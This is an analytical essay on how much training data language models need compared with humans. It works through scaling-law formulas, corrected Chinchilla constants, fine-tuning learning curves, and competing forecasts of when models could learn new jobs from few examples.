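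His example of the difference is running a restaurant. No human owner learned the trade by studying a collection of successful owners' emails and files or by practicing in a simulated restaurant, but people who expect language models to run restaurants usually imagine training them in one of these ways. An AI with the right algorithm would work out what it needed to know, as a capable new owner does, without anyone having to collect the data or build the simulation first.

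The brain shows that such learning is possible, but not how much of it is due to the algorithm, because the brain also has 150 trillion synapses, as Knoche points out. Gwern adds that researchers have proposed biologically plausible learning rules since 1949 and that none has clearly beaten backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights. Neuroscientists also haven't found any major feature of human brains that other primates lack. This is evidence against a special human algorithm, but weaker evidence against one that all primates share and nobody yet understands. Bouchard makes a similar diagnosis but expects a long wait, so the diagnosis alone is little help in predicting dates.

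### Letting AI find it

Forethought offers a reason to expect the discovery soon. In its argument, AI first becomes as good as people at AI research, then improves its own software very quickly, and the resulting systems learn the world's other jobs. The better learning algorithm would be found during that rapid improvement, so the data needs of today's models would be a poor guide to those of the models that eventually learn most jobs.

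To find where this could fail, Forethought divides data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage. A developer lacks quantity when it needs more of the data it already has, such as more motions for the same court. It lacks quality when its examples show the skill done badly, and coverage when none of them show the skill at all. New narrow tasks mostly lack coverage, and Forethought agrees that AI companies would start the last stage without data on most real-world work. It expects the companies to fill these gaps quickly because the new systems would need so little data.

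Forethought describes four ways models might reach human data efficiency. Researchers might find better algorithms for training from scratch, though Forethought is unsure about this because it isn't clear how much the data efficiency of training has improved so far. They might extend in-context learning, probably by letting models build up internal "thoughts" that aren't made of words. Models might learn from synthetic data that they generate from a little real experience. Or a huge automated search might find an entirely different method.

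An algorithm that AI researchers developed on digital tasks would then have to work in hospitals and factories. Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Engineers designed the Transformer for text, and it now also handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people can also use it to study string theory.

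The distinction is sound, but only the human example shows an algorithm that transfers to new fields and needs little data there. The Transformer learns about images from very large numbers of images, and AlphaZero played millions of games. In both cases the algorithm transferred but still needed a lot of data. An algorithm could work in every field and still need 200 checklists in each. Forethought suggests testing this by developing a method on some digital tasks and then trying it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and antiquated government IT systems. Success across all of these would be good evidence of transfer to other office work, but weaker evidence of transfer to jobs where mistakes take months to show up.

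The argument may also be circular. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could delay the first stage, because developers might have to build training data for most parts of AI research. It also expects that when AI first matches human researchers overall, it will still learn less efficiently than they do. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter suggests that research on a moving frontier requires good judgement about new ideas, which researchers must learn from few examples. If so, AI would need human-like data efficiency before it could do the research meant to produce that efficiency. Forethought expects people to keep doing the work where data is scarce at first, and thinks AI systems working alone could get by with constant checking and testing. That might be enough for a slow start, but it makes the date very uncertain.

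### Three hundred years in four months

For the last stage, Forethought relies on its plan to record 1,000 workers in each job for four months, which would give the AI about 300 years of experience. If a person becomes competent in three years, that is about 100 times what the person needed, so the plan could succeed even if the AI learned only 1% as efficiently as people, provided that watching is as good as doing. Watching is usually worse, because the AI can't try things and get corrections as a trainee does, and a recording leaves out most of the reasons for what the worker did.

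The plan also depends on employers, many of which regard their data as what protects them from competitors. AI suppliers usually promise never to train on it. Forethought thinks AI developers could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or could train a separate model that only the owner may use. It admits that bargaining could still break down. In its example, three firms each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, so at least one of them gets $3 or less. If only two sell, the industry earns $5 and the firm that held out can claim $4, so each firm would like to be the one that holds out. Skills specific to one role would take longer still, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job.

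Critics doubt the timetable even if everyone cooperates. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. Engineers would need months of such data to begin, their first attempt would fail, and they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks these delays would add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of experts severely limits that work.

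*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* makes the more basic objection that for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist, so learning more from each example wouldn't help. Simulations don't solve this, because an AI can't judge success at a task it doesn't yet understand. The objection is strongest for unwritten knowledge, such as a judge's dislike of long footnotes. It doesn't rule out an AI that learns from its own experience at work, as new employees do, but if a supervisor has to correct the AI's drafts, those corrections are expert labels.

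Even if every stage of Forethought's scenario went to plan, labels would still be needed, though they would be cheap and quick to collect. Byrnes's AI restaurant owner, which learns from public information and the results of its own decisions, comes closer to needing no labels.

### What each argument predicts

If knowledge and size explain most of the gap between models and people, models should need steadily fewer examples to reach a given level of performance as they grow. This should hold on tasks that are new to the models, and when the large and small models were trained on the same material. Without these conditions, a larger model might need fewer examples only because its developer had already bought labels for similar tasks.

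The number of examples a model needs can fall steadily as models grow without reaching zero. In an invented example, a model with one trillion parameters needs 200 checklists, and every tenfold increase in size cuts that number to a third. A model with 150 trillion parameters, one for each synapse in the brain, would still need about 18. Needing only one checklist would take more than 60,000 trillion parameters. The forecast would come true much sooner if greater size also raised the model's score above the threshold without any examples, so researchers need to track the score without examples as well as the number of examples needed.

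If language models need more data than people because they are missing an algorithm, their need for expert labels could stay flat for years, then drop suddenly when somebody finds the algorithm. It could also fall gradually before then.

| Possible finding | If knowledge and size explain the gap | If a better algorithm is still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Examples to threshold fall steadily as models grow | Expected | Possible |
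| Examples to threshold stay flat as models grow | Evidence against | Possible |
| A new training method cuts them sharply at the same model size | Not expected | Expected at some point |

Gwern's proposal relies on model size, but it predicts that performance on new problems would stay poor while the model memorised its training data, then improve abruptly. A flat trend among conventionally trained models therefore wouldn't count against it.

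Present trends can therefore weaken Knoche's case, but they can't confirm or refute the case for a new algorithm. Forethought's version of that case is easier to test than Byrnes's because it includes a milestone, AI systems taking over AI research, and Byrnes gives none. If labels per task still hadn't fallen several years after that milestone, Forethought would be wrong. According to Transformer, the two camps mostly agree that AI needs new methods but disagree about when they will arrive, with guesses ranging from months after AI automates its own research to 20 years or more.

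## How much data larger models save in pretraining

If the argument from size is right, larger models should need less data than smaller ones. Researchers have measured this most carefully in pretraining, and Patel's tenfold limit is based on the formula they use.

### The formula and its constants

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

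Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but to use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice produced models far too large for their training text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

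$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because no model can predict every word. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, while the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. If $b$ is 0.37, for example, ten times as much text shrinks the data term by 57%. A program finds the five constants by adjusting them until the predicted losses are as close as possible to the measured ones, giving less weight to outliers.

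Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same compute.

The published constants were wrong, though. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, then refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded $b$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when $D$ is in the hundreds of billions. The published constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio that Chinchilla used.

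| Source of constants | $E$ | $A$ | $a$ | $B$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

### The most that size can save

Suppose a model with $N$ parameters trains on $D$ tokens, and a model with unlimited parameters reaches the same loss with only $D'$ tokens. The larger model's size term is zero, so its data term has to equal both of the smaller model's terms together:

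$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Dividing both sides by $B/D^b$ and taking the $b$-th root gives the saving:

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{A/N^{a}}{B/D^{b}}\right)^{1/b}$$

The saving therefore depends on how much of the original model's extra loss comes from its size. Adding parameters helps little if the model is limited mainly by a lack of data.

Patel's calculation is for a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss possible for its computing budget. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a developer who doubles the model's size has to halve the text. At the best split, a 1% increase in size would reduce the loss by as much as a 1% increase in text, which means that $aA/N^a = bB/D^b$. The ratio inside the brackets is then $b/a$:

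$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

This comes to 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones, so Patel's "factor of ~10" slightly overstates how much data larger models save. For Chinchilla, which isn't exactly at the corrected optimum, the size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075. An infinitely large model would match its loss with about 188 billion tokens, 7.4 times fewer than Chinchilla used.

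In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel considers the suggestion that models only need to grow to the size of the brain. By his figures, the brain has 100 trillion synapses and models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, so models would have to become 20 times larger. With the corrected constants, a compute-optimal model 20 times larger would need about 4 times less data.

He leaves out models that are deliberately small for the amount of text they were trained on. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers train small models far past the compute-optimal amount because they are cheap to run afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B, which Je and Raffel fine-tuned, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. With the corrected constants, its size term is 0.173 and its data term is only 0.032. Most of its extra loss therefore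 comes from its small size, so a larger model could reach the same loss with far less text.

| Increase in parameters | Data saved, compute-optimal model | Data saved, 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 45 times |
| 100 times | 5.3 times | 100 times |
| Unlimited | 7.1 times | 166 times |

The table uses the corrected constants. With the original constants, the maximum saving for the small model is 55 times using the printed values and 78 times using the unrounded values.

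Even with these larger savings, models need far more data than people. Fifteen trillion tokens is 75,000 times Patel's human total of 200 million. A model of unlimited size would still need between 90 billion and 270 billion tokens to match the small one, or about 450 to 1,350 times the human total. Patel is right that size alone can't close the gap with a human lifetime, but his tenfold limit understates how much less data a larger model would need than the small models many companies use.

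### How far the bound can be trusted

The compute-optimal figure depends little on the constants. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the same 245 results separately for each model size and gets values of $b$ from about 0.3 to 0.6. With those two values, the formula gives savings of about 8 and 5.

The figures for the small model are much less certain. Fifteen trillion tokens is 30 times the most that Hoffmann and colleagues used, and restoring the digits they rounded off raises the result from 55 to 78. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the formula to training runs that used less compute and predicts the results of runs that used more, and the predictions get worse as the difference in compute grows. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) warns that a reliable fit also needs runs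 at a wide range of tokens per parameter. A figure of 166 is best read as possibly a hundred or so.

Unlimited parameters are an even bolder extrapolation, and the formula may have the wrong shape there. Because it simply adds the two terms, a larger model reduces the loss by the same amount whether it has a little text or a lot. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this isn't so. In their measurements, extra parameters helped more when the model also had more text. The additive formula was accurate in the middle of the range but missed by several per cent where size and data were most unbalanced, which is where the bound applies. They proposed a version with one more constant, $k$:

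$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}\right)^{k}$$

When $k$ is 1, this is the original formula. In their main fits, $k$ was between 0.31 and 0.45. On their own training runs, the new version cut the average error in predicting much larger runs from 5.17% to 0.70%.

Patel's argument for the bound still works with the better formula, because two models have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, whatever the value of $k$. Only the fitted constants change. For compute-optimal models, the maximum saving falls from 8.1 to 2.7 on their own runs and from 14 to 7.7 on a larger public set of 404 runs. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the new constants give maximum savings of very roughly 40 and 80 for the two sets of runs.

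These fits also differ between datasets. On the original Chinchilla results, $k$ was about 0.77 and the new formula predicted about as well as the old one. Videau and colleagues think part of the difference comes from how carefully each team set the learning rate and batch size. They don't claim that a single set of constants describes all language models.

Both formulas also assume that adding parameters never makes a model worse, but it can when a developer has little text and trains on it repeatedly in the usual way.

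### Getting more from the same text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied how to train language models with plenty of compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. Repeating the text and enlarging the model both helped at first. Then the models began to memorise the text, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on new text than one with 600 million.

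The remedy was to strengthen weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily with size, following

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

with $N$ in billions. By this formula a model with 300 million parameters is 0.17 above the limit of 3.43, and one with 1.4 billion is only 0.04 above it. Better training made extra parameters more useful at first, but nearly all the benefit was gone after a few billion.

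Kim and colleagues separately trained three models with 300 million parameters each, averaged their predictions, and got a lower loss than they predicted for a single model of any size, possibly because each model learned different patterns from the same text. They then combined averaging with larger models, stronger weight decay and repeated passes over the text. They estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result, even with unlimited compute.

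Patel's bound therefore limits how much data larger models can save under ordinary training, but it doesn't limit the savings from better training. The two savings may overlap, so multiplying 7 by 5 could overstate the combined saving. The figure of 5.17 is also an extrapolation from fitted curves to infinitely many infinitely large models. But some of the gain was achieved at a practical size, since a single model with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate the predictions of eight models, kept 83% of the improvement from averaging.

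The result closest to teaching a model something new comes from Kim and colleagues, who continued pretraining an existing model on about 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, using repetition and averaging. This worked better than ordinary training on all 73 billion tokens, and they estimated that it reduced the data needed by a factor of 17.5. The saving was larger than any they found when training from scratch, but 4 billion tokens is still far more than anyone could hire experts to write.

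Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining recovers 60% of the improvement from 20 times as much text. That is equivalent to less than 12 times as much text (60% of 20), because the first few doublings bring most of the benefit. If test scores improve in proportion to the fall in the data term, it is equivalent to about 4 times as much.

Another approach tries to replace some of the text with patterns from cellular automata, which aren't language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step, each following the same rule based on its neighbours. In pre-pretraining, a model learns to predict these grids before it trains on text, which requires working out the hidden rule from earlier steps. Researchers had reported that this made training on text more efficient.

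Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, with a 5.4% improvement in perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss. They then changed the random starting values of the model's token representations. This improved both methods, but it improved ordinary training more, and the advantage disappeared. Much of the reported gain seems to have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

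Pre-pretraining on grids helped when it was added to training on only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, even with better starting values. The advantage was gone by 1 billion tokens. When grids and text were compared using the same total compute, the grids never did better, and repeating 100 million tokens of text worked better. The models also forgot what they had learned from the grids once they were trained on text. Mixing the two throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve their predictions of text.

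Stern and colleagues also describe the NanoGPT Slowrun, a 2026 contest in which every entrant uses the same 100 million tokens of web text and has essentially unlimited compute. That amount of text is within the range of language a child might hear, and close to the 100 million words that Gwern proposes for enormous models. The contest rewards data efficiency directly, whereas developers mostly compete to build the best model for a given cost.

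The exponent $b$ determines whether such methods can do more than divide the data needed by a fixed number. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for $b$ when only data is limited. Words far apart in a text are weakly related, and a model needs enough text to distinguish the relation from chance. The noise in an estimate from $D$ tokens shrinks as $D^{-1/2}$, so if the strength of the relation falls as $n^{-c}$ at a distance of $n$ tokens, the greatest distance at which the model can use earlier words grows as $D^{1/(2c)}$. If the remaining uncertainty about the next token after $n$ earlier tokens falls towards its limit as $n^{-g}$, the extra loss falls as $D^{-g/(2c)}$.

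Both $c$ and $g$ can be measured from text, and the resulting exponent matched the learning curves of two kinds of network on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. If the theory holds more widely, the exponent depends mostly on the text, and changes to these networks would shift the learning curve without making it steeper. Kim and colleagues similarly predict that their saving would persist with more text but not grow without limit. However, the theory applies only to networks that quickly learn to use all the words within reach, and it might not hold for a learner that didn't have to discover relations between words by counting them.

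### Why equal loss is not equal skill

All of these savings are for reaching the same average loss on ordinary text, which is a poor measure of how well a model can do one narrow job. For example, if one token in a million depends on knowing a particular court's rules, cutting the loss on those tokens from 10 to 0 lowers the average by only 0.00001, which is too little to notice in a pretraining curve. Two models with the same average loss could therefore perform very differently on that court's filings.

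Average loss also makes learning look smoother than it is. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 100 training runs. For a typical token, the loss stayed high, dropped within a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The average falls smoothly because it combines many such drops that happen at different times. So a model that needs 7 times less data to reach a given average loss doesn't necessarily need 7 times less data to learn each skill.

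Loss is some guide to ability, since the models that Kim and colleagues trained with better methods also scored 9% higher on average across three standard tests. But it is a strange scale for comparing models with people, because even the language models of 2022 were better than people at predicting the next token, and what people learn to do well from 200 million words is a different set of skills.

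Facts provide a more direct measure. *From Data to Knowledge* fits a curve to the chance that a model recalls a fact after meeting it $x$ times in training:

$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

A higher $\alpha$ means the model learns from fewer repetitions. For two Llama-style models trained on the same Wikipedia text, $\alpha$ was 0.103 with 208 million parameters and 0.120 with 360 million. The formula implies that a fact must appear about 240 times for the smaller model to have an even chance of recalling it, and about 110 times for the larger one. The larger model is 1.7 times the size and reduces the repetitions needed by a factor of 2.2. For a compute-optimal model enlarged by the same amount, the corrected pretraining formula gives a smaller saving, a factor of about 1.6.

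On facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, the larger model scored 32.7% and the smaller one 29.1%. On more common facts, the larger model scored slightly lower, at 85.4% against 88.7%. The comparison covers only small models, and the repetition counts are rough because they include every sentence that contains both of a fact's names.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested the same idea with tasks instead of facts. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented puzzles. They varied how often the examples appeared, from about 1,000 in every batch to one in every ten batches. In one puzzle, the model had to learn a hidden order among 100 arbitrary tokens and say which of two came first. The other was a form of addition in which totals wrap round, as on a clock. They held back half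 of the examples for testing, so a model couldn't succeed just by memorising the ones it had seen.

Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. The puzzles were new to every model, and large and small models trained on the same kind of mixture, so the comparison meets two conditions for a fair test of the argument from size.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to interference. Each training example of a rare task changes a model's weights slightly in a useful direction. A small model uses the same weights for common material, so the next batches of ordinary text undo the change before another example arrives. A large model has already learned the common material well enough that ordinary text no longer changes those weights much, so the small changes can build up.

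They checked this by changing the gaps between examples while keeping the total number the same. When 100 examples arrived together every 100 batches, the models learned the task less well than when one arrived in every batch. They also measured the direction in which ordinary text pushed the weights most involved in the task. In a model with 20 million parameters, that push often overlapped with the direction the task required, apparently by chance. In a model with 1 billion, there was almost no overlap.

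This also means more data can't always make up for a model's small size. In a simpler mathematical version of the experiment, a small network used its limited capacity on whatever reduced its average error most, and training it ten times longer didn't help with the rare tasks. The same network could have learned those tasks if they had been more common. Similarly, unlimited text removes the data term from the pretraining formula but leaves the size term, $A/N^a$.

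The experiment doesn't show how many examples a frontier model would need to learn court formatting, because the puzzles are only three tokens long and the largest model is small by current standards. But it suggests why larger models might need fewer examples, especially for skills that are rare in their training text. Huang and colleagues point out that making a task more common in the training data may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger, which is roughly what developers do when they buy practice filings from lawyers.

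## How many examples a pretrained model needs for a new task

A developer buying practice filings from lawyers to train a model needs to know how many to buy. Researchers can measure how many examples a pretrained model needs by fine-tuning it on datasets of different sizes and testing each version on new cases. The number ranges from a few dozen to several thousand, and neither pretraining curves nor the model's score before fine-tuning predicts it well.

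### Thirty tasks, one model

Je and Raffel fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on each of their 30 tasks, using 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples. The tasks come from medicine, law, banking, sport and general reasoning, and most ask the model to choose a label or an answer. When they rescaled the scores, they treated human-level accuracy as the best attainable score, or the model's own best score where that was higher.

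Median accuracy across the tasks rose quickly at first:

| Examples | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 49% | 67% | 70% | 78% | 82% | 87% | 92% | 94% |

The first 50 examples brought 40% of the total improvement, and doubling the data from 2,500 to 5,000 examples added only about one point. When Je and Raffel repeated the runs with other random selections of examples, accuracy on a typical task changed by one to three points.

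The tasks themselves differed far more than that. Some reached human level after a few dozen examples, while others hardly improved until the model had hundreds or thousands. Going 70% of the way from the starting score to the top score took about 1,100 examples on average, 90% took about 2,400, and 95% took about 3,300. The slow tasks pull these averages up. The averages are also a little too high because the counts are rounded up to the next dataset size tested.

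The correlation between starting accuracy and the area under the learning curve was only −0.31, so tasks with high starting scores tended, if anything, to improve more slowly. The puzzle about the order of events had the highest area, 0.770, with accuracy rising from 25% to 100%. On a puzzle about who is holding which object after several swaps, accuracy rose from 20% to 95%, but the area was 0.256, possibly because the model has to follow the swaps one at a time, which is hard to learn from final answers alone.

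A low starting score can also understate a model's ability. RTE, a standard test, asks whether one sentence follows from another. Random guessing would score about 50%, but the model scored 26% with no examples. The scoring program counted only exact matches with the expected answer, so the model was probably giving many answers in the wrong form. After fine-tuning, it scored 88%. On tasks like this, some of the first 50 examples presumably taught the model how to present an answer, as in the single-problem experiment by Wang and colleagues. A clearer instruction might have taught it that without any labeled examples.

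### Estimating the number in advance

Je and Raffel summarise each learning curve by the area under it. Let $x = \ln n / \ln 5000$, so that $x$ is 0 at one example and 1 at 5,000. They model the rescaled score as

$$f(x) = x^{p}, \qquad p = \frac{1-\mathrm{AUC}}{\mathrm{AUC}}$$

The exponent follows from the area, because the area under $x^p$ between 0 and 1 is $1/(p+1)$. Solving for $n$ gives the number of examples needed to reach a rescaled score of $y$:

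$$n = 5000^{\,y^{1/p}}$$

If the area is 0.8, slightly above the highest in the study, then $p$ is 0.25 and a score of 0.9 requires $x = 0.9^4 = 0.656$, or about 270 examples. If the area is 0.5, then $p$ is 1, $x$ is 0.9 and the model needs about 2,100 examples.

| Task | Area | Examples for half the improvement | Examples for 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 0.770 | 2 | 400 |
| School reading comprehension | 0.500 | 71 | 2,100 |
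| Swapped objects | 0.256 | 820 | 3,700 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.165 | 1,700 | 4,200 |

The formula is rough. Even with the correct area, it misses the measured curves by about 8% on average, and the smallest dataset had 50 examples, so the 2 in the table means only "very few". For recognising sentences that overrule an earlier legal decision, the area is 0.516. The formula then gives about 60 examples for half of the improvement, which is plausible, but about 2,000 for 90% of it, which is too many, because the model made all of its improvement with 1,920.

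Under the formula, every task also reaches its maximum by 5,000 examples, but in practice some don't. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and on questions from a medical entrance exam, the model was still below about 75% of human level after 10,000 examples.

Measuring the area takes thousands of labels, which a developer would rather not buy, so Je and Raffel try to predict it from 32. They run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples, take the 10% it is least confident about, and label 32 of those. For each of the 32, they compute the gradient, the direction in which training on that example alone would move the model's weights. They then compute the cosine of the angle between pairs of gradients, which is 1 if two examples push the weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The median cosine measures how closely the gradients align,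 and a straight line fitted to other tasks converts it into a predicted area.

The idea is that when gradients agree, learning from one example also helps with the others, so a few examples can improve the model a lot. The predicted areas were off by 0.086 on average, roughly 30% less than the error of about 0.12 from guessing the average area, 0.424, for every task. If the method predicts 0.5 for a task and the true area is within 0.086 of that, the model needs between 1,500 and 2,700 examples to get 90% of the improvement, and between 24 and 185 to get half of it.

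Even so, the method could save money. A developer who labelled 5,000 examples at the start to reach 90% would waste about 2,600 of them on an average task. A developer who labelled the predicted number, then added more if the model fell short, would waste about 700 and need one extra training run.

Je and Raffel also found that the agreement fell during training, from an average cosine of 0.21 before fine-tuning to 0.11 after 50 examples and 0.10 after 500. The first examples seem to teach something that all the cases share, such as the form of the answer, and what is left to learn differs from case to case. This fits the quick early rise in accuracy and the slow gain of the last few points.

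### What a larger model saves

All of these numbers are for a model with 8 billion parameters. Researchers have fitted two formulas for estimating how many fewer examples a larger model would need.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on English text and fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. They then asked how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss if it had started from random weights. They call this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that

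$$D_T = k\,D^{b}N^{a}$$

where $D$ is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of parameters. For models pretrained on text, $k$ was 19,000, $b$ was 0.18 and $a$ was 0.38. With 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters, so pretraining was worth nearly 500 times the fine-tuning data. The measured curves for that model show a factor of about 1,000, so the fit was only good to within a factor of two or so at that point.

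Now make the model ten times larger and keep $D_T$ the same. $N^a$ grows by a factor of $10^a$, so $D^b$ has to shrink by the same factor, and $D$ falls by a factor of

$$10^{a/b} = 10^{0.38/0.18} \approx 130$$

When half of the pretraining text was code in other languages, $b$ fell to 0.096, and the same calculation gives about 9,000. After that pretraining, extra Python helps so little that a small model needs a very large amount of it to catch up.

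Effective data is defined by comparing each model with another of the same size, so two models with equal effective data can have different losses. A larger model usually gets a lower loss from the same data, so the saving at equal loss should be at least as large as these figures. But Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python, and the formula works only when fine-tuning data is scarce. With plentiful data, small pretrained models did worse than models trained on Python from scratch.

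Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, measured the loss directly. They pretrained models with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters, using the same text for each set of sizes, and fine-tuned them to translate or summarise. Their formula is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}D^{b}}$$

where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $E$ is again the loss that would always remain. To keep the loss fixed, $N^aD^b$ has to stay the same, so a model ten times larger again needs $10^{a/b}$ times fewer examples. The table gives the results for training all of a model's weights.

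| Task | Fine-tuning examples | $a$ | $b$ | Saving from a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 100,000 to 4.5 million | 0.52 | 0.15 | 2,900 times |
| English–Chinese translation | 1 million to 25 million | 0.34 | 0.14 | 270 times |
| Summarising news | 100,000 to 900,000 | 0.24 | 0.087 | 570 times |

The savings in the last column are too unreliable for planning a budget. The largest dataset for each task was only 9 to 45 times the smallest, so all three savings lie far outside the range of the experiments. If the published exponents for German are correct to two decimal places, rounding alone means the saving could be anywhere from 2,100 to 4,200 times. Zhang and colleagues also tried LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. For LoRA on Chinese, the same arithmetic gives an absurd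 saving of over 2 trillion times.

Doubling a model's size cuts the examples needed by a factor of 5 to 11. This calculation is safer because a doubling is within or close to the range tested.

The savings are large because $b$ is small. On German, ten times as many examples removed only 29% of the loss above $E$, whereas a model ten times larger removed 70%. A small model therefore needs an enormous amount of data to match a large one. The savings come more from how little the millionth translated sentence adds than from how quickly a large model learns.

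Developers who buy expert labels usually have hundreds or thousands of them, and in that range the exchange rate between model size and examples is much lower. In *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned T5 models from Google with 77 million to 3 billion parameters on 12 tasks, using 32 to 2,048 examples. On most tasks, the 800-million-parameter model did about as well as the 3-billion-parameter one when it had four times as many examples. If that rate held over a wider range, a model ten times larger would need about a tenth as many examples, or 20 checklists instead of 200.

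| Experiment | Amount of fine-tuning data | Saving from a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Kirstain and colleagues | 32 to 2,048 examples | About 10 times, on most tasks |
| Hernandez and colleagues | From about 100,000 tokens | 130 times or more |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100,000 to 25 million examples | 270 to 2,900 times |

The tasks and models differ, so the table can't prove that the amount of data explains the pattern. But examples are a better substitute for model size when the learning curve is steep, and the curves in Je and Raffel are steepest at the start.

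### Can size replace labels altogether?

Zhang and colleagues' formula multiplies the effects of model size and data, whereas the pretraining formula adds them. If the effects add, even an infinitely large model needs a minimum amount of data to reach a given loss. If they multiply, a large enough model can reach any loss above $E$ with any amount of data, however small, although the formula breaks down at zero examples.

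The evidence for multiplying rather than adding is weak. When Zhang and colleagues predicted results they had held back, multiplication gave a lower average error than addition for German (0.0048 against 0.0079) and Chinese (0.018 against 0.022), but addition did slightly better for summarising (0.013 against 0.014). They estimated the effect of model size from only four models, and the predictions for the largest model on Chinese were poor.

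Experiments on newer and larger models add some support for multiplication. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on four tasks from customers of their company, Baseten, and checked the trend on models with up to 235 billion. With 5,000 examples, making a model ten times larger removed 51–60% of the loss above its minimum when they used LoRA, and 60–69% when they trained all the weights.

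They then tripled the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000. The loss fell by about 20% on a leasing task and about 8% on a security task, and these percentages were nearly the same for models with 4 billion, 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The larger models therefore benefited proportionally as much from more examples as the smaller ones did. If the effects of model size and number of examples simply added, the percentage should have been higher for the larger models, because the same reduction would have come off a smaller loss. This test is weak because the largest model was only 3.5 times the size of the smallest.

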